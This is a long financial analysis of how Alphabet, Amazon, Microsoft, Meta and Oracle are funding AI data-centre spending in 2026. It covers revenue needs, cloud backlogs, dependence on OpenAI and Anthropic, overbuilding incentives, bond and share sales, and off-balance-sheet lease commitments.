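The best argument that this can happen is that AI revenue has recently grown much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together booked $17.7 billion in 2025 and will probably book $85–97 billion in 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but revenue growing at that rate every quarter would still more than quadruple in a year. The $1.7 trillion is also within the $1.2–1.8 trillion that Bain expects from existing markets by 2031, so it doesn't depend on robots or self-driving cars.

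Goldman Sachs expects the cost of computing to fall between 2026 and 2030, which would widen margins. Over the same period, it expects the use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to grow 24-fold as people and businesses adopt AI agents. Cheaper computing also makes more tasks worth giving to an AI. Some of the benefit will never appear as AI revenue, and Tunguz acknowledges that the payback calculation leaves out AI the companies use in search, recommendations and their own engineering.

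AI's gains to the wider economy may be large enough to repay the spending. In a 2025 note quoted by Fortune (2025), Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI's productivity gains in the United States would bring owners of capital $8 trillion in present value, with a plausible range of $5–19 trillion. Present value discounts future income because money received later is worth less today. But this income goes to all companies that benefit from AI, and Briggs conceded that the eventual winners were unclear. For example, a bank that saves $100 million with AI might pay its AI supplier $10 million. Briggs was also reassured that AI investment was below 1% of US GDP, but Goldman now puts it at 1.8%.

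Spending could also change, which is the main weakness of Bain's and Gartner's forecasts. If revenue stalled in 2028, companies would be unlikely to spend $1.5 trillion in 2031. They would still lose money on equipment they had already bought, but the $4.2 trillion gap would not occur. Gartner's warning about write-downs applies only if AI providers keep spending at their current pace.

Falling prices could keep revenue from growing enough. For a 24-fold increase in token use to raise revenue elevenfold, the average price per token can fall by no more than about 18% a year. Competition could easily push it down faster, and lower prices and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter. Cheaper computing would protect the margins on new servers, but owners of older servers, who paid more for their equipment, would have to charge the same lower prices. Goldman Sachs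 lists the economic life of AI chips among the most critical assumptions in its forecast of $7.6 trillion of AI capex from 2026 through 2031. If that life is three years, the formula still requires about $1.7 trillion of revenue in 2030, but that would pay only for equipment bought from 2028 onwards. By then, the companies would already have had to recover the full cost of what they bought in 2026 and 2027.

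Some forecasts look easier to meet because they start from a larger revenue base. LPL (2026), an American brokerage, calculates from consensus estimates that the business can earn a mid-teens percentage return if revenue grows more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030. That revenue probably includes much more than AI products, since AI revenue growing 30% a year from its 2025 level would fall far short of $1.7 trillion.

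Whether AI revenue can repay the spending also depends on which years' spending is counted. Goldman's target of about $474 billion a year for the 2026–27 purchases is three times what customers will probably pay for AI in 2026. Revenue would have to grow 44% a year to reach that target by 2029, which looks achievable, although some of the money also has to cover older equipment and go to AI developers. Goldman expects another $4.14 trillion of spending in 2028–30 but leaves the return on it for a later analysis. Zhao applies the same ratio of revenue to capex and finds that the 2028–30 purchases would need about $3.4 trillion more in revenue.

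## Why the companies kept raising their spending

The companies raised their budgets while spending was already growing much faster than revenue. In *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026), Jander calculates that revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while capex grew by 60%. Their plans in the spring implied revenue growth of 15.5% and capex growth of 80% for 2026. Executives justify the spending mainly by citing customers they cannot yet serve and contracts they have already signed. Competition and the use of AI in their own products also matter, but are harder to measure.

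### More customers than computing power

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In a shortage, new equipment starts earning money almost as soon as it is running. In July, for example, Hood said that when Microsoft got more work out of its existing servers, it sold the extra capacity within the same quarter.

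The other two large cloud companies describe the same shortage. In July, Alphabet's chief executive called the company "supply constrained" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and businesses, up from 16 billion three months earlier. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year. Jassy said customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

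Cloud sales support these claims. Growth sped up at all three companies in the third quarter.

| Cloud business | Revenue, July–September 2026, $ billion | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 37% |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 43% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 82% |
| **Total** | **109.9** | **56%** | |

AWS grew 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years (Bishop, *AWS growth hits 39%*, 2026). Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time, reporting a 48% increase to $33.2 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48%*, 2026).

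Some of Google Cloud's 103% growth may not last, because it came from hardware that customers pay for once, rather than computing power they rent every month. Google has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for customers to install in their own data centres. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company describing these sales as "a meaningful contributor" to growth. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said growth was very strong even without the TPU systems, but gave no figure.

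The three companies sold $39 billion more cloud services than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of 56%. Their combined capex grew by about 85%, based on Fitzgerald's growth rates. Some of that difference comes from the usual delay between buying equipment and renting it out. The rest reflects the companies' bet that demand will still exceed supply when the equipment is ready.

A seller's claim that it cannot keep up with demand is fairly weak evidence by itself, because customers in a shortage may ask several suppliers for the same capacity. The rise in chip rents during 2026 is better evidence. But even a real shortage shows only that customers want more computing at today's prices, and AI developers' demand also depends on funding from their investors.

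### Contracts already signed

When a customer signs a long contract, the cloud company adds the promised payments to its backlog. If Larch Hosting signs a three-year contract for $120 million, its backlog rises by $120 million and its revenue doesn't change. After a year of service worth $40 million, Larch has booked that amount as revenue and has $80 million of backlog left. If the customer then goes bankrupt, most of the $80 million disappears.

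Larch also needs enough servers to deliver what it has sold. A large backlog therefore gives a company reason to expect revenue and also obliges it to spend.

In the spring, Microsoft's backlog was $627 billion and Google Cloud's was $460 billion. The next table gives later figures.

| Backlog, $ billion | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 678 | 677 |
| AWS | about 498 | 578 |
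| Google Cloud | 514 | about 530 |
| **Total** | **1,690** | **about 1,785** |

The June figure for AWS is the $1.69 trillion total minus the other two companies' figures. Its September figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), and Microsoft's comes from *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026). Google Cloud's September figure is the least certain because it is converted from a headline number of 3.7 trillion, which must be in yuan, at about seven yuan to the dollar (王, 2026, *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿*).

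Microsoft expected to deliver about 30% of its June backlog, or roughly $203 billion, within a year. At that rate, it needed to sign about $50 billion of new business between July and September to keep its backlog flat. The portion due within a year had grown 37% since June 2025, while the portion due later had grown 112%. Most of the increase is therefore revenue that Microsoft will not record until at least mid-2027. The backlog also covers all of Microsoft's business contracts, including ordinary office software, so it is a poor measure of demand for AI.

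A backlog can understate future sales too. Pichai said in July that existing Google Cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%.

#### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2025, an analyst asked how concentrated Microsoft's backlog, then $392 billion, was. Hood replied that it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft has since published enough information to calculate a minimum for OpenAI's share.

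By June 2026 the backlog had grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. A year earlier, it was about $368 billion. If none of that was OpenAI's, the other customers' contracts had grown to about $461 billion, and OpenAI accounted for the remaining $217 billion, or 32% of the total. Its share is higher if it was already in the backlog in June 2025.

Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. If Microsoft had already included all of that in its backlog in June, the two AI developers accounted for at least 39% of the total.

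Anthropic's minimum commitments to all suppliers, including Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, total $389.9 billion. Adding OpenAI's $217 billion gives $607 billion, about a third of the three cloud companies' combined backlog. The share is rough because it includes what Anthropic owes SpaceXAI and leaves out anything OpenAI has promised Amazon or Alphabet.

If all of Anthropic's computing commitments ran until May 2033, they would average about $60 billion a year, close to the $68 billion annual rate of its third-quarter revenue. To keep computing costs at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need sales of about $125 billion a year. That is plausible given its growth in 2026, but the cloud companies are relying on growth that has not happened yet.

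Azure's current growth also depends heavily on OpenAI, which paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June. If all of these payments count as Azure revenue and OpenAI paid no more than $6 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, Azure's sales to other customers grew by at most 41%, compared with 48% for Azure overall. If OpenAI paid only $3 billion in that earlier quarter, sales to other customers grew by 19%.

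#### Investments that return as cloud sales

Microsoft owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic. Critics call these investments circular because an AI developer can spend the money on its investor's cloud servers.

Suppose Larch Hosting pays $10 million for a stake in an AI developer, which spends all the money renting Larch's servers. Larch's revenue rises by $10 million. If running the servers costs $4 million, its cash from operations rises by $6 million before tax. Free cash flow also rises by $6 million, because buying the stake doesn't count as capex. But Larch has $4 million less in the bank, and no outside customer has paid anything. In return, Larch owns a stake that could become very valuable or worthless.

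Stakes like these also affect reported profit. Microsoft's profit in the June quarter included a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter, after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua.

The companies answer that most of their customers are not AI developers. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion of yearly cloud revenue came from outside the leading AI labs, as did all the growth in its backlog that quarter. Pichai said demand came from a range of industries and countries, and Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers. Hood also argued that Microsoft can switch its infrastructure between models and uses, which would make it less dependent on any single developer.

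Microsoft's 90% is less reassuring than it sounds because its cloud revenue includes office software that people bought long before the AI boom. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in that fiscal year. This was 11% of its cloud revenue, but about 24% of Azure's $100 billion if all of it went through Azure.

A better test of circularity is whether the AI developers' customers pay enough to cover the computing bills. Anthropic's do, since computing took about half of its revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's position is much weaker, because its September run rate of almost $50 billion equals about $12.5 billion a quarter, and Microsoft alone received $10 billion. OpenAI also has to pay staff and other suppliers, so it almost certainly needs investors' money to cover some of its bills. The charge of circularity therefore fits OpenAI better than Anthropic.

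### Why rivals may build too much

Each company might keep building even if all of them would earn more by holding back. The table gives invented yearly profits for two cloud companies, A and B, in a market with too little demand to use all the capacity they could build.

| Profit in $ billion (A, B) | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A builds** | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

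If company B holds back, company A earns $14 billion by building and $10 billion by holding back. If B builds, A earns $6 billion by building and $3 billion by holding back. A therefore earns more by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies build and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both held back.

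The real market resembles the table in several ways. Customers who find no capacity at one cloud company can go to another and take other business with them. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) notes that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all say their AI customers also buy more ordinary computing and storage. The companies also drive up each other's costs by competing for the same components. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its 2026 budget to these higher costs.

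Amazon has the most to lose. AWS is still the largest of the three cloud businesses, but its share of their combined revenue fell from 47% to 42% in a year because the other two grew faster. Google Cloud's share rose from 21% to 28%, partly because of hardware sales.

Jassy's defence of Amazon's plan in October fits the rivalry argument. He called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". He also argued that Amazon has to invest to keep its lead, and told analysts, "We can fund this plan." Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue within five to ten years. From its current run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year to get there in ten.

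Pichai made a similar argument in July 2024, when he said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any equipment it didn't need for AI. His argument was more convincing then, because the four largest spenders' combined capex was about $250 billion that year, roughly a third of what they plan for 2026. Search and YouTube could absorb a small surplus of servers, but probably not one on the current scale.

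The rivalry argument partly conflicts with the claim that demand exceeds supply. If customers would rent every server that A and B could install, each company would earn more when both build than when both hold back, and there would be no dilemma. Rivalry becomes a problem only if the companies together build more than customers will pay for. The growth in cloud sales and chip rents suggests that they had not done so by October 2026, but it doesn't show whether they will in 2027, when their budgets will be larger again.

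The companies' executives know about this risk. When an analyst asked in July about overbuilding, Satya Nadella said everyone was reading *1873*, a book named after the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. He expected ups and downs but said the long-term shift to AI was clear.

### Returns that never appear as AI sales

At Alphabet and Meta, these returns come mainly through advertising. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call* in April, Pichai (2026) said AI features were bringing people back to Google Search more often, and Search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter. By July, more than a billion people a month were using AI Mode, which answers searches with AI-written text.

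Search revenue growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, even though the number of searches grew at its fastest rate in five years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months, and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together, those two increases account for the 12%. Ad clicks did not keep pace with searches, perhaps because AI answers gave people less reason to click.

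AI may still have prevented a worse result by keeping people from switching to ChatGPT. Search brings in about $253 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so losing a tenth of that would cost Alphabet about $25 billion a year. Under Tunguz's payback assumptions, protecting that much revenue would justify about $60 billion of equipment, less than a third of Alphabet's 2026 budget. Defending Search can therefore explain a substantial part of Alphabet's spending, but not most of it.

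Customers who use Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase, according to S&P Global. But people who ask an assistant about a product may already be more likely to buy it, so Rufus probably causes only part of the difference.

Meta depends on indirect returns more than the others because it sells little cloud computing. It told investors in October that its AI, Muse, is expensive to run, but that it expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse would then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", so Meta is spending before that revenue arrives.

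AI also saves the companies some work. Pichai said a team working on Google's Chrome browser expected to finish a two-year project in three months, and Alphabet's finance department uses AI agents to reconcile charges and pay invoices. Microsoft's headcount fell 2% in the year to June while its revenue grew 18%. It is hard to say how much AI contributed, since Microsoft was also running a voluntary retirement programme and cutting jobs at Xbox. Its operating expenses still rose 10% in the June quarter, partly because its researchers needed more computing power. None of the companies has published a total for its savings from AI.

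### How shareholders reacted in October 2026

Shareholders could restrain the spending, and in October many of them sold. Meta's shares fell after it reported its results, and Alphabet's fell almost 13% the day after its report. Chittum calls that the worst trading day in Alphabet's history.

| Third-quarter results | Cloud growth | Free cash flow | Other results | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
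| Alphabet | 103% | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | Search grew 12%; analysts expected 15% | Almost −13% |
| Amazon | 39% | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | Revenue, profit and advertising below expectations | About −7%, after hours |
| Microsoft | 48% | Positive | Revenue and profit above expectations | About +4%, after hours |

The company with the fastest cloud growth had the biggest fall, so weak demand for AI cannot explain this pattern. Investors seem to have worried about the older businesses that pay for the construction. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the fund manager David Wagner, who said Google Cloud had done its job and added, "The problem is everything else." Wagner noted a fear that AI was eating into Search. The analyst Luke Lango thought the problem was how Alphabet would pay for its data centres, since it had sold new shares in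 June and was spending more cash than it earned.

Microsoft could still fund its capital spending from its own operations. It told investors in July that it expected free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) contrasts Microsoft, which has strong cash flow, with rivals that have to raise more money from investors.

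Microsoft was also the only one of the three whose cloud revenue grew faster than its capex, which rose by about 30% from a year earlier. But late deliveries held back its spending, and the July change in lease accounting removed about $15 billion from capex in the second half of the year. If half of that fell in the third quarter, capex would have grown by more than 50% without the change, slightly faster than Azure. The accounting change doesn't improve free cash flow, so it doesn't explain Microsoft's advantage there.

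This evidence is limited to three share prices in one week, and the figures for Amazon and Microsoft cover only the first hours of trading after their reports. Still, investors seem willing to accept enormous spending from a company that can pay for it out of its earnings.

It is unclear whether falling share prices will change the companies' plans. Alphabet and Amazon said they would spend more in 2027 in the same reports that set off the selling, so their next guidance will better show whether they respond to it. Oracle's experience suggests the effect could be weak. By the spring of 2026, according to Jander, its shares had fallen more than 57% since it agreed to provide $300 billion of computing for OpenAI, and it was still building.

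### If demand fell

If demand fell, the shortage would end. Hood has said that Microsoft could then slow its purchases of chips first, since it orders them fairly late and they are its largest expense. It could also delay construction or leave finished buildings without servers. This is plausible for Microsoft, but other companies may be less able to cut back. Alphabet, for example, had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September.

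Signed contracts would give more protection, because a customer such as Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if it needs less computing. But the customer must still be able to pay, and the same fall in demand would hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. Microsoft's contracts with thousands of ordinary businesses are safer, but they would justify only enough equipment to deliver what Microsoft has already sold. They could support its existing spending plans but wouldn't give it a reason to raise them.

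Rivalry might keep spending high for a while, especially if executives thought the fall was temporary and expected a competitor to gain from any pause. But a lasting glut would remove the incentive. Company A earns $14 billion by building alone because B has no room for the customers who want to move. If B also has idle servers, A gains few customers and still has to pay for its new servers.

If businesses stopped buying AI services, the companies' own uses of AI would survive best. Google would still have to defend Search, and Meta would still use AI to choose advertisements. Ordinary cloud customers would also still need servers. Hyperscalers would probably spend much less than in 2026, but more than the $155 billion a year they spent before the boom, because AI is now part of their main products.

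## Where the money came from

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for almost all of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. That cash kept growing in 2026, but capex grew about three times as fast, so the companies also sold bonds and shares and signed long leases.

### Cash from operations

Epoch AI compares the five companies' operating cash flow with their capex, the cash they pay for property and equipment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the group's free cash flow would fall to zero.

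With capex growing 70% a year and operating cash flow growing 23%, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises 38% a year (1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38). A company whose operating cash flow is now 50% higher than its capex would be spending all of that cash flow on capex in about 15 months.

The date is an extrapolation and depends on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend in a different quarter moves the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. In the spring, the investment bank Jefferies similarly projected that capex would take 92% of operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

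The results came close to Epoch AI's estimate. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft generated about $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If the decline was by the same amount each quarter over those two years, the four companies generated about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and including Oracle's deficit would probably take the group's total below zero.

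The estimates for single companies did less well.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trend reaches zero | Free cash flow so far |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before mid-2026 | −$23.7 billion in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
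| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than its trend projected, and Meta's a year earlier. Free cash flow may not stay negative after one quarter, but turning negative early shows that the trend overestimated it for both companies.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March. Capex took nearly all of that money, so free cash flow still fell to $1.2 billion, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

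Microsoft's position is good, but its free cash flow makes it look slightly better than it is. Microsoft relies more than the others on finance leases, and most of the rent on these counts as debt repayment, which is not deducted from free cash flow.

Together, the four companies still covered their capex with cash from operations over those twelve months, but Microsoft's surplus does not fund Amazon's capex. Free cash flow also leaves out dividends, share buybacks and purchases of stakes in AI developers, so a company can need outside money before its free cash flow reaches zero.

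The shortfall will probably grow in 2027. Reuters figures in The Next Web's July article show the five companies' capex rising by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by only about $340 billion, a difference of $194 billion. The four larger companies generated $209 billion in the year to September 2025. Subtracting the difference leaves only about $15 billion, before counting Oracle's deficit.

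Brill (2026) is more pessimistic in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, predicting that hyperscalers' free cash flow will fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill wrote in late November, after Amazon and Alphabet had said they would spend more in 2027, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The predicted recovery deserves more caution, because Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold these companies' debt.

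### New shares

In June 2026 Alphabet announced it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, and a day later increased the amount to $84.75 billion. FactSet (2026) describes this as the largest equity transaction by any listed company. A company pays no interest on shares and has no date by which it must repay the money, but each new share leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

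Only $44.75 billion of the total is for general purposes such as AI capex. That includes $10 billion from a private sale of shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group that Warren Buffett built. The other $40 billion is a programme to sell shares gradually at the market price, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares as pay. This still frees cash that Alphabet would otherwise have spent on that tax. The money for general purposes equals about 22% of Alphabet's planned capex for 2026, compared with 42% for the total.

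FactSet suggests that Alphabet sold shares early because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to ask the same investors for money. Alphabet's cash flow did not turn negative until the following quarter, which fits this explanation.

Oracle needed the money sooner, and raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its fiscal year to May 2026. That was about twice its cash shortfall of $23.7 billion. It must have kept the rest or spent it on something other than capital spending, such as repaying old debt. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion more in the year to May 2027, roughly half of it by borrowing.

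### Bonds

Borrowing raised far more money than share sales did. FactSet calculates that the increase in the five companies' debt equalled 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. Capex in the later period was about $490 billion, so their debt grew by roughly $157 billion.

Brill gives each company's bond sales in 2026, up to late November.

| Bonds sold in 2026, $ billion | In dollars | In other currencies | Total |
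|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **158** | **71** | **229** |

Microsoft, the only company in the table with reliably positive free cash flow, sold no bonds. Amazon's bond sales were more than twice its twelve-month cash shortfall. Alphabet's bonds and general-purpose share sale total about $125 billion, although its free cash flow in the third quarter was only -$9.1 billion. Amazon and Alphabet seem to be raising money ahead of their larger 2027 budgets.

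Almost a third of the bonds are in currencies other than the dollar, which lets the companies reach investors who buy few dollar bonds. In *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*, the investment firm Apollo counts $48 billion of bonds in European currencies alone, more than three times the total for all of 2025.

Some of this money does not have to be repaid for decades. *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that Google sold a rare 100-year bond in February. If servers last six years, Google will replace them about 16 times before it has to repay the principal.

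June 2026 was the busiest June on record for sales of American investment-grade bonds. *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026) puts sales at $175 billion by June 26, 60% more than at the same point in 2025. Nvidia, a chip maker, and SpaceX, a rocket company with AI data centres, sold $25 billion each. Their combined $50 billion accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, so they contributed more to the record than the five usual hyperscalers did.

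### Why the counts of new debt differ

XTB's article put borrowing by five companies at $160 billion, while the Federal Reserve counted more than four times as much by October. The table lists the main counts by size. The Morgan Stanley figures come from *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (Ajmera, 2026), and S&P Global's come from *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026). The Bank of England's forecast comes from *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Morningstar, 2026), and the Federal Reserve's count comes from *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

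| Who counted | Whose debt | Period | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTB | Five hyperscalers | 2026, up to June | 160 |
| S&P Global | Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | First half of 2026 | 225 |
| Morgan Stanley | All AI-related borrowers worldwide | January to May 2026 | 236 |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers, including SpaceX | All of 2026, forecast | More than 305 |
| Morgan Stanley | All AI-related borrowers worldwide | All of 2026, forecast | Nearly 570 |
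| Federal Reserve | All borrowers funding advanced computing | 2026, up to October | More than 680 |

XTB's and S&P Global's totals differ mostly because they count different companies. Without Nvidia's $25 billion, S&P Global's count is $200 billion. If that count also includes SpaceX, removing another $25 billion leaves $175 billion, and XTB's earlier cut-off could explain the remaining difference.

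S&P Global's total was almost eleven times that of the first half of 2025, which implies about $21 billion for that earlier period. But the Bank of England's forecast for 2026 is only somewhat more than double the 2025 total. Both can be right if the companies did most of their 2025 borrowing in the second half of the year. The "nearly 1,000%" in Ma's headline therefore reflects a very low starting point. S&P Global also projected $400 billion for all of 2026, which now looks too high for the hyperscalers themselves.

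The Bank of England's $305 billion is $76 billion more than Brill's total. SpaceX's June bonds account for $25 billion of the difference. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, mentions a $32 billion SpaceX debt deal in November, which would account for much of the rest if the Bank counts it. Faisal also cites Bloomberg data showing that hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion by then, in nine currencies.

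Morgan Stanley's forecast of $570 billion in borrowing for 2026 was cautious. The bank counted $236 billion in the first five months, or about $47 billion a month. Reaching the forecast would take about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, which is barely faster, although the bank expected borrowing to speed up in the second half. The Federal Reserve's count works out to about $68 billion a month, but it is based on a different definition.

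That definition is broad. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve includes public bond sales and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell only to large institutions without registering them with the SEC. It excludes deals that a borrower negotiates privately with a few lenders under another exemption, so even $680 billion is too low as a total for all AI borrowing. EconoTimes also reports an estimate of about $368 billion for investment-grade borrowers alone, so companies with weaker credit probably account for much of the wider totals.

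The central banks' percentages look even harder to reconcile. The Federal Reserve puts advanced computing at about 31% of this year's investment-grade corporate borrowing, up from less than 6% in 2023. It counts everyone who borrows to fund advanced computing and leaves banks and other financial companies out of its comparison. The Bank of England gives about 8%, counting only hyperscalers and dividing by investment-grade issuance worldwide.

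All these figures cover new borrowing, some of which repays old bonds. Estimates of the five hyperscalers' total debt are just as confusing. FactSet puts it at about $700 billion in mid-2026. The headline of Dina (2026), *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*, gives half that, but the article also says the companies added $350 billion while doubling their debt over five years. That would bring the total to $700 billion, in line with FactSet. Brill's figures, which show an increase of $365 billion since the end of 2024 alone, support the higher total.

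### Commitments outside reported debt

A company normally records a lease as a liability when it can start using the building, not when it signs the contract. If it signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre that opens in 2028, the commitment appears in the notes to its accounts until then, but not in its debt.

Meta owns part of the projects in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors and lenders have to provide about $33 billion of the $41 billion cost. That $33 billion does not count as Meta's debt until Meta starts renting the buildings, although the investors and lenders depend largely on Meta's rent to get their money back.

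The size of Meta's commitment depends on how it is measured. Suppose, for illustration, that the $33 billion is a loan at 6% interest and that Meta's rent repays it over 20 years. The rent would be about $2.9 billion a year, or $57 billion in total. When the lease begins, Meta's accountants would discount the later payments and record a liability of $33 billion. The same commitment would therefore add nothing to Meta's debt in 2026, $33 billion once both buildings are in use, and $57 billion to any count that adds up future rent.

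A shorter lease would reduce the liability Meta records. If Meta signed for four years at the same rent, it would owe $11 billion in total and record a liability of about $10 billion. But the projects would still owe their lenders $29 billion when the lease ended, and the lenders would want protection in case Meta left.

A residual value guarantee provides that protection. The tenant promises that the buildings will be worth an agreed amount when it leaves, and pays the difference if they are worth less. If Meta guaranteed $29 billion and the buildings sold for $20 billion, it would pay $9 billion. The guarantee costs nothing while data centres are scarce, but Meta would most likely have to pay after a fall in demand for AI, when it could least afford to.

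Large technology companies can support weaker borrowers in this way without immediately affecting their own balance sheets. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole chain, from technology companies and data-centre developers to the utilities that supply them.

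#### What the large totals include

FactSet estimates that the five hyperscalers have about $820 billion in lease commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. Other counts also include purchase contracts, guarantees and ordinary debt. Ma gives the totals from the rating agency Moody's and the newspaper Nikkei, and EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) lists what the Bank of England includes in its estimate.

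| Count | Amount | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet | About $820 billion | Five hyperscalers | Lease commitments not yet on the balance sheet |
| Alphabet | $924 billion | Alphabet only | Future purchase commitments |
| Moody's | $1.2 trillion | Hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet deals, over $820 billion of them for data centres under construction |
| Nikkei | $1.65 trillion | Five hyperscalers | Leases and long-term purchases of chips and servers |
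| Federal Reserve | More than $3 trillion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Broadcom | Over $1 trillion of leases not yet begun, and over $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees |
| Bank of England | Just over $4 trillion | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX | Leases, purchases, guarantees and backup facilities, plus existing debt |

These amounts overlap, so adding them together would double-count. FactSet's $820 billion and the data-centre part of Moody's total are almost identical and probably describe mostly the same leases. Moody's treats its $1.2 trillion as equivalent to debt, because the companies will have to pay the rent.

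Nikkei's total has grown eightfold in four years and already exceeds the $1.35 trillion of debt that Nikkei counts on the companies' books. That debt figure is almost twice FactSet's, so Nikkei probably includes leases in progress or other liabilities. Alphabet's $924 billion at the end of September is more than half of Nikkei's total for five companies, which Ma reported in July. Either the companies signed large new contracts over the summer, or Nikkei counts only some of Alphabet's purchases.

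The two central banks' totals are closer than their headline figures suggest. The seven companies in the Federal Reserve's count also have about $800 billion of ordinary debt, which would raise its total to roughly $3.8 trillion. The remaining difference from the Bank of England's $4 trillion is small, given that only the Federal Reserve includes Nvidia and Broadcom and only the Bank of England includes SpaceX. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, as expecting the ordinary debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts that in the second quarter.

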